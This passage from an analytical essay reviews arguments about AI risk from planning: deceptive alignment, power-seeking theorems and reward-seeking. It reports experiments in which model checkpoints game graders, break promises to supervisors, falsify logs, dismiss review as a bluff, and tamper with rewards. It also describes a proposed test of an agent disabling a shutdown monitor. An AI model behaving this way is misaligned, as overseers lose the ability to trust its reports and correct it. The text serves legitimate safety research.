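bits, and the model assumes that training chooses the x that makes this largest. Take P = 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = 10x². With 20 situations, the best x is 1, so the network's own search supplies 1 bit out of about 500. With 400 situations, the best x is 20, and search supplies 20 bits out of 35. A language-model agent faces far more than 400 kinds of situation. However, many of them can share a solution, which the formula ignores, and Hubinger and colleagues say themselves that it relies on questionable simplifications.

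"Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests that search is more likely in systems that can store intermediate results. The example agent does this when it writes out its reasoning. When it lists several edits and picks the one most likely to pass the tests, the text contains a small search, and the task instructions supply something like an objective. It is unclear whether this counts as optimization under the paper's definition, because that definition was written to describe a network's internal algorithm.

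An agent that doesn't use its predictions to choose actions isn't searching, so it lacks the kind of objective the argument requires. An agent that uses its predictions without searching is a harder case. A network could store the consequences of its actions, much as the successor representation does, and look them up to steer toward a harmful outcome. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Their underlying worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Ngo and colleagues avoid the problem by not requiring an explicit objective function, partly because it is hard to specify what would count as one. Their version therefore covers more systems, but it gives interpretability researchers something less definite to look for.

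The most demanding part of the argument is deceptive alignment, in which a network performs well in training only because doing so serves a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that will run five times. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can change its weights after each of the first two runs, but not after later ones. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three.

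For this to happen, the agent needs an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the updates will stop. The example agent could have learned about what training selects for from pretraining text, which includes many descriptions of how developers train language models. An objective that extends beyond the next update is more doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would encourage one, though tasks whose effects carry over from one run to the next might.

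### Power-seeking without any mechanism

Alex Turner, whose 2024 post prompted the two opposite remarks about language models, had earlier helped to prove theorems that say nothing about how an agent works. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there:

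POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for a reward function R, and E averages over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

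The main results come from counting the ways rewards can be assigned. Suppose that in Pac-Man, going left leads to a ghost and ends the game, while going right gives a choice between a cherry and an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The ghost gets the 10 in two of them, and in the other four the best policy is to stay alive. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and has other states it could remain in, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid permanent shutdown. "Most" means that for any reward function, at least half of the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states make avoiding shutdown optimal, leaving out ties.

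Seeking more power doesn't by definition make an action optimal for most reward functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action seeks more power but is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This is possible because power depends on how much reward the agent could get on average, not on how often an action is best.

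These proofs don't depend on any of the definitions of "model-based". The theorems would apply to an agent that looked up its actions in an enormous table, or to one that made predictions but didn't use them to choose actions, as long as its policy was optimal. Training could find such a policy for a small maze by trial and error, but in an unfamiliar office network, an agent that didn't use predictions would be optimal only by luck. Applying the theorems to capable agents in new situations therefore usually means relying on planning to explain their competence.

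Trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, answer this objection by replacing optimality with a weaker condition. They treat any decision-making procedure as a function of some setting, θ, which might be a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if every setting that makes it favour A can be rearranged to make it favour B. If n distinct rearrangements always do this, and no two starting settings produce the same rearranged setting, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

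When B contains more outcomes because the agent has stayed alive, the agent stays alive under most settings. A procedure that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, but one that picks an outcome at random is trivially retargetable, because it survives two times out of three whatever the setting.

That last example answers the objection, but it also shows how weak a claim "tends to seek power" can be. An agent that faced ten such choices in a row and picked at random would survive all ten less than 2% of the time. It would not notice or resist someone reaching for the off switch. People who worry about losing control of AI have in mind an agent that keeps getting past different obstacles, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent will do this. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish retargetability, a property of the training process, from power-seeking, a property of the resulting policy.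 They speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want to direct them at many tasks.

Nor do developers choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, and reply that it may be hard to specify one of the minority that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. (Whether a trained agent pursues its reward function at all is a further assumption.)

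### An explicit model that keeps learning

Byrnes (2021) makes the most specific assumptions about architecture, in *My AGI Threat Model*. The AGI he describes has a learned world model, value function and planner. When it considers a plan, the world model predicts what would happen and the value function evaluates whether that would be desirable. This design meets even the narrow version of the explicit-model definition, which requires the agent to use its model at decision time. Byrnes considers the design likely because it extends systems such as MuZero and because the human brain seems to work roughly this way.

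All three parts keep learning after deployment. Byrnes gives the example of a planner that notices it could invent a better microscope if it had a smaller laser. The value function must then assign value to smaller lasers, or the agent can't break the problem into steps. But continued learning can also change what the agent's goals mean in practice. An AGI might be scrupulously helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book that convinces it that everything has a mind, and stop valuing human lives above those of ants. It might also protect its present goals by interfering with the rewards that would change them, much as people put their phone across the room to avoid the temptation to check it.

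The example agent has no separate world model or planner, and its weights don't change during deployment, so Byrnes's argument as written doesn't cover it, even if it plans well. His assumptions are narrow, but the agent he assumes is goal-directed by design, so he can skip the hardest question facing the other arguments, which is whether a network has hidden planning inside it.

Language-model agents already pick up new ideas from the text in their context, so they may not need continued learning. Byrnes answers that an AGI must be able to learn an idea in one conversation and refer back to it indefinitely. Notes in searchable files would meet part of that need. Fixed weights may also protect developers less than they appear to, because a company that regularly retrains its agent on records of the agent's own work creates a slower version of the same loop, in which the agent's current behaviour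 affects its later goals.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, are less specific about architecture but add a time horizon to the planning definition. They focus on long-term planning agents, which prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period. Making predictions without using them wouldn't satisfy this definition, because the agent's preferences have to follow its expectations. An agent that plans carefully until the tests pass and then stops may not satisfy it either, since it has little use for influence that would only help it next year. This exclusion is less reassuring as developers give agents longer tasks. Earlier work by Cohen and colleagues, which Ngo and colleagues cite, concerns goals tied to the feedback mechanism itself, such as maximizing the reward that a supervisor records.

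### How far the arguments share a premise

Official assessments also describe the relevant abilities without specifying a mechanism. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, lists capabilities that could help an AI system undermine human control. They include making and carrying out plans, deceiving people, finding ways to evade oversight, and using information about how people could modify the system. The list doesn't require a separate world model or any particular training method. The report adds that the system would also have to use these capabilities against human control, whether because its goals were misaligned or because someone directed it to.

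A reasonable hypothesis is that most of the risk arguments require a system to use predicted consequences to guide its actions toward outcomes, but don't depend on the algorithm used to train it.

| Argument | Definition that its premise fits | If predictions are idle | Depends on how the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues | Planning, read loosely | Fails, except for reward hacking | No |
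| Carlsmith | Planning, or reliably similar behaviour | Fails, except in the version without planning | No |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Planning, by search with an explicit objective | Fails | No |
| Turner and colleagues | None | Holds if the policy is optimal | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | Planning over a long period | Fails | No |
| Byrnes | Explicit model, used at decision time | Fails | Yes, it must keep learning |

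The hypothesis holds for four of the six arguments. It doesn't hold for the power-seeking theorems, which require no predictions, or for Byrnes's argument, which depends on a particular architecture and on learning that continues after deployment. Reward hacking and Carlsmith's version without planning are smaller exceptions within arguments that otherwise fit. "No" in the last column means only that the premise doesn't specify a training method. The method can still affect how likely the premise is to be true, as the formula from Hubinger and colleagues suggests.

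Using predictions to choose actions is also far from enough to make a system dangerous. AlphaZero does this at every move, but its model covers only a board and its goal ends with the game. The example agent's model covers much more, and it plans at least some of its decisions. Nobody has established whether it pursues the same goals from one task to the next, or whether predictions about people and power influence its choices the way its prediction about the billing module might.

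A version of the billing test could examine the second point. A researcher would stop the agent partway through a long task and edit its reasoning to include a prediction that a monitoring program will shut it down before it finishes. In a comparison run, the inserted prediction would be that the program will only record the agent's work. If the agent tried to disable the monitor in the first case but not the second, a prediction about losing control of the task would have guided its action, whatever algorithm had trained it.

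## Whether a trained agent pursues its reward signal

Most of the risk arguments apply whatever algorithm trained the agent, but they leave open which outcomes the agent would pursue. It might pursue the reward itself, and the training algorithm matters more to that question. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a reward signal, which suggests that a capable enough agent will want reward and will take control of the signal if it can. Researchers call this wireheading. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that this expectation confuses the purpose of the training with the motives of the agent.

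### Reward as a multiplier

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. After a success, these methods strengthen whatever computations produced the agent's actions, and those computations may have nothing to do with reward.

Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing trash and bins at those moments, so the updates strengthen computations about trash. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could seize the button, but its choices come from computations about trash, and pressing it wouldn't put any trash away. The robot also has a reason not to press the button, because the resulting updates would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of putting away trash.

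Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. Such an agent doesn't have to represent reward explicitly. Turner expected capable agents to value reward only weakly, if at all, and as a secondary motive.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects too. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main aim.

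Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't show that a trained agent will pursue its reward signal either. They typically assume that the agent tries every action in every situation repeatedly, which real agents don't do. For example, a robot may never press its reward button during training, and then it gets no update for pressing it.

### Where the formula stops helping

The policy-gradient formula supports Turner's basic point. The return only multiplies the gradient, so the network doesn't need to receive reward as an input or, unlike a Q-learning agent, predict it.

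But the formula doesn't rule out a network that predicts its reward and acts on the prediction. If that prediction contributed to a successful action, the update strengthens it like anything else. Imagine a network that gives each possible action the score

w₁ × (would this do what the user asked?) + w₂ × (would the grader reward this?)

The grader is whatever assigns the reward, such as a test suite. Each question gets a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, the answers are accurate, and the network favours actions with higher scores. When both questions have the same answer for every available action, both weights have the same gradient, so an update changes them equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. When the answers differ, perhaps because a faulty test accepts a fake repair, the reward follows the grader by definition. Updates in these cases raise w₂ and lower w₁, and no task has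 the opposite effect.

Real networks are far more complicated, and a careful developer makes such conflicts rare. Still, the example shows how a policy-gradient method could produce an agent that pursues reward if the network already has something like the second term.

In 2022, Turner doubted that a trained agent would pursue its reward signal. Turner argued that a network trained from scratch to put away trash, for example, would learn about trash long before it learned about reward, so it would develop motives related to trash first. In a 2025 follow-up, Turner withdrew this argument for language models, because pretraining teaches them what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

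### Whether AlphaZero optimizes reward

In the 2024 LessWrong discussion of Turner's views, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that Turner's claim ignored systems that plan. (Gwern is the commenter who described OpenAI's move to language models as a move to model-based reinforcement learning.) The two argued about AlphaZero, whose search uses both the rules of the game and a network that evaluates positions.

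Gwern argues that the network is only a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves computation. If the search runs long enough, every branch ends in a finished game, where the rules supply the true result and the network's estimates no longer matter. Gwern also notes that Go programs of this kind give up territory when ahead to make victory safer, and take big risks when behind. That makes sense if they pursue only winning, since a program that pursued territory for its own sake would hold on to it.

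Turner replied that AlphaZero searches over a learned evaluator rather than over reward. The evaluator learned from past results and might favour something that usually accompanied wins, such as capturing pieces. Turner would agree with Gwern about a system that optimized mostly by searching over the reward itself.

The two-room world shows how both can be right. Room A has just become empty, but the agent's evaluator still rates corridor 1 at 10 and corridor 2 at 4. If the agent searches one step ahead from the hub, its search stops at the corridors, so it relies on the evaluator and goes Left. If it searches two steps ahead, it finds the rooms' rewards of 0 and 4 and goes Right.

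Near the end of a game, AlphaZero's search can reach actual results, but at the opening almost no branch does, so it relies on its evaluator's estimates. Its predecessor AlphaGo combined the evaluator's estimate with the results of random games played to the end, as one contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* explains. Gwern is right that further training tends to correct the evaluator, but after developers freeze the weights, only deeper search can make up for its remaining errors.

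### "Optimized for" and "optimizing for"

In the same 2024 thread, Lawrence Chan observed that people easily mix up "optimized for", "optimizing for" and "optimal for". A policy is optimized for reward if training adjusted it to get more reward. It is optimizing for reward if it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. It is optimal for reward if no other policy would get more.

A policy can be optimized for reward without pursuing it. In the two-room world, a policy that always goes Left is optimal while room A gives a reward of 10, but it keeps going Left after that reward is gone. Conversely, an agent with a faulty map can pursue reward and fail to get it.

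Chan uses the distinction to identify a mistake in some arguments about wireheading. If an agent could get more reward by seizing its reward signal, the optimal agent would do at least as well as one that seized it, but it doesn't follow that training will find the optimal agent. Chan thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this mistake in a passage that Turner had criticized.

### A network that reads its own rewards

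The AlphaZero argument doesn't apply directly to the example agent, because the agent doesn't run a search program, but Gwern's other argument does. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a game with two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns by REINFORCE to pull the rewarded lever, which is on the left. If the developers then freeze its weights and swap the levers, it keeps pulling the left one.

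If a recurrent network receives its past rewards as input and its training includes swaps, it fails perhaps five times after a swap and then changes levers, even though its weights are frozen. Gwern concludes that the model-free training algorithm produced a model-based learner inside the network, and that this inner learner does optimize reward. The network that Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained on the two-step task behaved similarly.

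As with the Sokoban agent, the training algorithm doesn't determine how the finished policy works. But the example is weaker evidence about what the network pursues. Gwern acknowledges that a one-line rule for when to change levers could replace the inner learner. And because pulling the right lever and getting the reward are the same event in this game, nobody can tell which one the network pursues.

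The example agent also lacks the reward input that the recurrent network relies on. Only the training program uses the agent's score, after the attempt ends, so during a task the agent can only predict it, perhaps from the instructions, the test output, or a grading script left in a folder. Gwern adds that a network shown a sign for which lever gives the reward would learn to follow the sign without a single failure. For a language model, information about the grader could serve as that sign.

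### What each side would predict

Suppose the example agent is repairing a program. What it does in three unusual situations would depend on what it pursues.

| What the agent pursues | A faulty test accepts a fake repair | It learns that the grader now prefers another coding style | It could overwrite its recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working program | Makes a real repair | Keeps its style | Leaves the score alone |
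| Passing tests | May submit the fake | Keeps its style | Leaves the score alone |
| The grader's approval | May submit the fake | Changes its style | Leaves the score alone |
| The recorded reward | May submit the fake | Changes its style | Overwrites the score |

Turner's argument supports the first two rows, because working programs and passing tests usually accompany reward, while Gwern's supports the last two. Gwern has cited reward hacking by Claude as a sign that language models optimize reward, but fake repairs fit three of the four rows. Turner makes the same point by distinguishing specification gaming, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well, from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake.

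Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude toward tampering with its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against the last row, at least for that model, but doesn't help decide between the other three. The coding-style test is more informative, and researchers ran a version of it in 2026.

### Reasoning about graders

The first evidence came from models' written reasoning. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They studied checkpoints, or saved copies, from part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that is outside the task's story.

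Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of ability and in alignment evaluations, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In the alignment evaluations, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this part of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because metagaming also rose in a task where the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model also searched its files for a grader more often.

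Later safety training reduced metagaming much more in one task than in another. In a task that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the drop in the log task means that the model changed its reasons or stopped writing them down. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, metagaming appeared in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

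A model can reason about its grader without doing what the grader rewards. The forum post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of whether a model follows its instructions or a hint about reward. The prompt asks for an odd or even number, while a stray field hints that the other kind earns a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the finished o3. It did so even when it had to decode the hint from a deliberately obscure programming language.

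The model was responding to what the field meant, since it didn't follow the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss". This makes it less likely that the model took the hint as an instruction. It also sometimes followed the hint even when it had been told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some of those cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

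### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A capable model that is given hints in a prompt may suspect it is being tested and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbooks about what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers. They then fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which, for example, the grader rewards one way of writing loops and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

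If behaviour follows the grader in both copies, the model is seeking reward in the paper's sense. The two parties' preferences must conflict because, in preliminary tests that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that others shared it, so a change in style might have been an attempt to please the user. The documents also never showed a model acting on the grader's preferences, so the model had no examples of that behaviour to imitate.

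The researchers applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, again from before safety training, using three questions of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints' tendency to side with the grader rose during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the rise is unlikely to come only from later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents.

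In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
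|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A motive to pass tests (the second row of the earlier table) doesn't explain the increase, because the tests were the same in both conditions. A second honesty test gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models they had trained to please one particular party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. The exact size of a gap is therefore less trustworthy than its growth from one checkpoint to the next, and they measured that growth in a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

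Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to pursue reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On one style question, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 after this training for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues describe another model trained to reward hack, called Hacker-Opus. The checkpoint they started from never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, and they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment they later observed.

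### An urge or a goal

A sceptic in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* interprets such behaviour as an overpowering urge rather than the pursuit of a goal. A reply cites the experiments with opposing beliefs. These rule out an urge with fixed content, such as finishing every task at any cost, because the late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But the model could still have a general habit of doing whatever it believes a grader rewards. Like the reward-as-cue learner in the two-step task, a model with that habit could respond correctly without comparing consequences.

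At least sometimes, though, the model did compare them. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint considers admitting that it cannot finish the task honestly. It predicts that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark the attempt as a failure. It decides to make the promise and break it. If the written reasoning drove the choice, this meets the planning definition, with the grader's verdict as the predicted consequence.

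Evidence from other models' internals suggests that such predictions can affect behaviour even when they don't appear in the text. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's activations in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed behaviour and lowered the reward the model earned in training, so the model was using that representation.

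Turner was right that a policy-gradient method doesn't by definition make an agent want reward. But the 2026 results show that such training can make a pretrained model's choices depend increasingly on how it expects a grader to score them. The example agent's training resembles the o3 run closely enough that we should expect some of the same tendency, at least on tasks like those in its training. If the agent has this tendency, the grader's approval is, in Ngo and colleagues' terms, an outcome that it represents and sometimes acts to bring about. We don't know whether it does so consistently enough for approval to count as a goal.

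These experiments don't refute Turner's prediction about reward optimizers. The prediction fails only if ordinary training produces a system that chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, and also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The number test comes close to meeting the first condition, since the model ignored the only thing the user had asked for. None of the experiments shows a model that reliably tries to change its recorded reward.

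They also don't show why a model wants approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim from further training. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argues that a model with a hidden long-term aim wouldn't expose itself by following such a crude hint. The post's author replies that the model tested had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. Models with either motive would behave alike as long as they believed that a grader was watching and could still change them.

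## Inferences about safety that switch definitions

People argue about an agent's safety from a label, such as "model-free" or "has a world model", without testing the agent. Some of these arguments sound valid only because a word changes meaning between premises.

### From model-free training to no planning

A reassuring argument runs:

1. Developers fine-tune language-model agents with model-free methods.
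2. Model-free agents act from habit.
3. Therefore, language-model agents do not plan.

If this worked, most of the risk arguments would not apply to such agents.

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, state the second premise carefully. They use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of human thought into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. They liken model-based agents to System 2 because these agents use a model to plan. They call a model-free agent a pure System 1 thinker because, once training ends, it acts by looking up what its fixed policy assigns to the current state.

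This describes the Q-learning agent well, which only compares two stored numbers at the hub. It also seems to fit the example agent, whose weights are fixed and whose training strengthened whatever had worked before, as practice strengthens a habit.

Ashton and Franklin define model-free agents as ones that "do not learn or have a model of the world". This definition combines a fact about training, whether the agent learned a model through reinforcement learning, with a fact about the finished agent, whether it has one. A table of action values neither learns nor has a model, because it stores only those values. The example agent's policy-gradient stage fitted no transition model, but the network had already learned to make predictions about tools during pretraining. The first premise is therefore true of the training method, while the second is plausible only for agents that have no model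 to plan with. The Sokoban agent shows that an agent can plan even though its training was model-free.

"Looking up" is also ambiguous. Reading an entry in a table takes one step, but a policy may need any amount of computation to produce an action. AlphaZero, for example, maps a board position to a move even when it runs a long search to find that move. Ashton and Franklin note that model-based and model-free training both produce a policy function, so having one doesn't distinguish agents that plan from agents that act from habit. The example agent also performs thousands of these lookups per task, one for each token, and each result becomes input to the next. Even if every token came from habit, the agent could still compare two edits and choose one over the course of the text it generates.

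The analogy with human thought doesn't add evidence. Ashton and Franklin warn that psychologists disagree about what defines the fast and slow systems and whether they work in turn or in parallel. Some think slow answers just involve more of the same kind of processing.

Even if the conclusion were true, it would be less comforting than it sounds, because Ashton and Franklin's main thesis is that an agent can intend an outcome without planning. They discuss a legal definition on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They suggest that reward can stand in for the want and training experience for the belief, though they admit that this may stretch the word "belief". They also count the means necessary to an intended result as intended, so a recommender system that maximizes engagement might intend to change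 its users' preferences if that is how it succeeds. The users' preferences would change even if the system hadn't planned it, and whether or not we call the change intentional.

The first premise implies only that any planning ability came from pretraining or emerged as the policy improved. Someone would still have to test the agent's decisions, as in the billing example, to find out whether it plans.

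### From a recoverable model to a goal

Another argument leads to an alarming conclusion:

1. General agents contain world models.
2. Model-based agents pursue goals.
3. Therefore, general agents pursue goals.

The first premise comes from the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and it means that an outsider could reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from a competent agent's choices. The second is true of systems like MuZero, which search a model for actions that bring reward. But an agent doesn't necessarily search the model that an outsider can recover from its choices, and even if it does, we can't tell from that alone what the agent is searching for.

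Researchers can't use the theorem to discover an agent's goal, because they have to supply the goal themselves. Richens and colleagues relate an environment, a goal and a policy. Planning produces a policy from the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the environment. Richens and colleagues' algorithm recovers the environment from the policy and the goal. In the two-room world, a researcher could tell the agent to reach room A, then room B, and work out from its choices where the corridors lead, but still wouldn't know where the agent would go without an instruction.

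It is hard to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. An agent that always goes Left might be pursuing room A or corridor 1, or it might just go Left. To identify a reward function fully, a researcher needs to see the best policy in several environments. Finding a goal that fits the behaviour also proves little, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, it may be possible to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random.

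A system such as a weather simulator can model part of the world without pursuing any goal. Some safety proposals rely on this. Their proponents want to avoid the dangers of agents by building passive oracles, which answer questions about the world without acting in it.

The theorem's agents are goal-directed by assumption, since they achieve almost any goal that someone gives them. A defender could point this out in reply, but the argument would then depend on that assumption instead of on the world model. The goals also come from whoever gives the instructions, while most of the risk arguments are about goals that an agent would keep regardless of its instructions. An agent could be very good at pursuing assigned goals without having any goals of that kind.

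A better defence is that a world model makes goals easier to pursue, because a planner can reuse it for any well-defined objective. A small change in training, or a malicious user, may therefore be enough to make an agent with a world model pursue a harmful goal competently. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about which goals the agent has now.

The argument also needs the premises that the agent uses its predictions to choose actions and that it favours the same outcomes from task to task. Ngo and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a goal. The experiments that reversed a model's beliefs about its grader are the right kind of evidence for these premises, unlike a proof that a model is recoverable.

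### From separate models to checkable agents

The last argument concerns oversight:

1. People can inspect an explicit world model and check plans against it.
2. Language-model agents have world models.
3. Therefore, people can check these agents' plans in the same way.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what such checking would require. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In one example, a language model translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same thing as the C program, but without certain security flaws. The world model describes what inputs the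 program can receive and what an attacker can do.

In this scheme the checker has the world model, and the AI itself can be uninterpretable. Suppose room A is off limits. A checker with a model of the corridors can block Left at the hub, whether the agent planned its route or read it from a table of action values. Ashton and Franklin describe such a checker for reinforcement learning, called a shield, which sits between the agent and its environment and blocks actions that would break a rule. The shield works even if the agent has no world model, so it doesn't depend on the second premise.

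The quality of the checker's model matters a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from level 0, no world model at all, to level 5, where none is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. A trained black-box simulator reaches only level 1, which is also the most one could claim for a language model that predicts what a tool will return. They give a simple calculation of what errors cost. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

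(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one error in 1,000 steps and a task of 1,000 steps, that guarantees only 37%. With one error in 10,000, it guarantees 90%.

Richens and colleagues give the best argument for using the agent's own model instead of a separate one. Developers may build capable agents for environments that nobody knows how to model, so a checker would have no separate model to check the agent against. The theorem suggests that a model could be extracted from the agent instead. That model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, which is when people would need it most.

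This is a distant prospect for the example agent because it doesn't meet the theorem's premises. The algorithm also estimates one transition at a time. The test environment has 20 states and 2,000 transitions, but a folder in which each of 100 files may be present or absent has about 10³⁰ states. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

Also, the algorithm estimates how the environment really works, not how the agent believes it works. That is the right information for predicting whether a command will erase a database, but checking whether the agent is trying to deceive its user requires knowing what the agent expects. Richens and colleagues show that the algorithm would return the agent's own model if the agent acted almost optimally according to that model, but this assumes that the agent has one and follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it difficult to extract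 beliefs reliably from black-box systems.

| Source of the predictions | What a checker learns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model that experts have audited | What an action would do | Building it for complex environments |
| Separate learned simulator | What an action would probably do | Errors in unfamiliar situations |
| The agent, when prompted | What the network predicts if asked | The agent may not act on that prediction |
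| Recovery from the agent's choices | How the environment works | Strong premises and enormous numbers of states |

Developers already use learned simulators to check proposed actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a fine-tuned language model simulates each proposed action and the agent proceeds only if the predicted outcome is good. Another system predicts the test reports for several candidate repairs and picks the most promising repair before anyone runs the real tests. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) argues for a separate model on the grounds that a language agent may hallucinate what its actions will do, whereas developers can test a separate model against observed transitions. This slightly overstates the difference, because the ECHO researchers tested an acting network's own predictions against real terminal output.

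Checking one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination. Deleting either a file or its backup loses no data, but deleting both does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns of this gap and adds that the specification may be wrong or the formal model inaccurate. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) avoids the problem of an inaccurate model by restricting itself to domains whose rules people can specify. The same program then serves as both the environment and the model, so the two can't differ. Open-ended work with websites and people has no such program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but notes that they are still hard to construct.

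People can therefore check a language-model agent's actions to the extent that they have an accurate separate model, a specification that covers the harm, and a chance to intervene before the agent acts. Calling the agent model-based does not guarantee that they have any of these.

### Planners that find flaws in their own objectives

The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposes putting the explicit model inside the agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an architecture of six modules, including a world model, a cost module and an actor that searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost. In slides from a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) says such systems should be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In another talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that language models rely on fine-tuning. LeCun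 (2026) still describes agents powered by world models as controllable and safe, and his company, AMI Labs, says they can plan "subject to safety guardrails".

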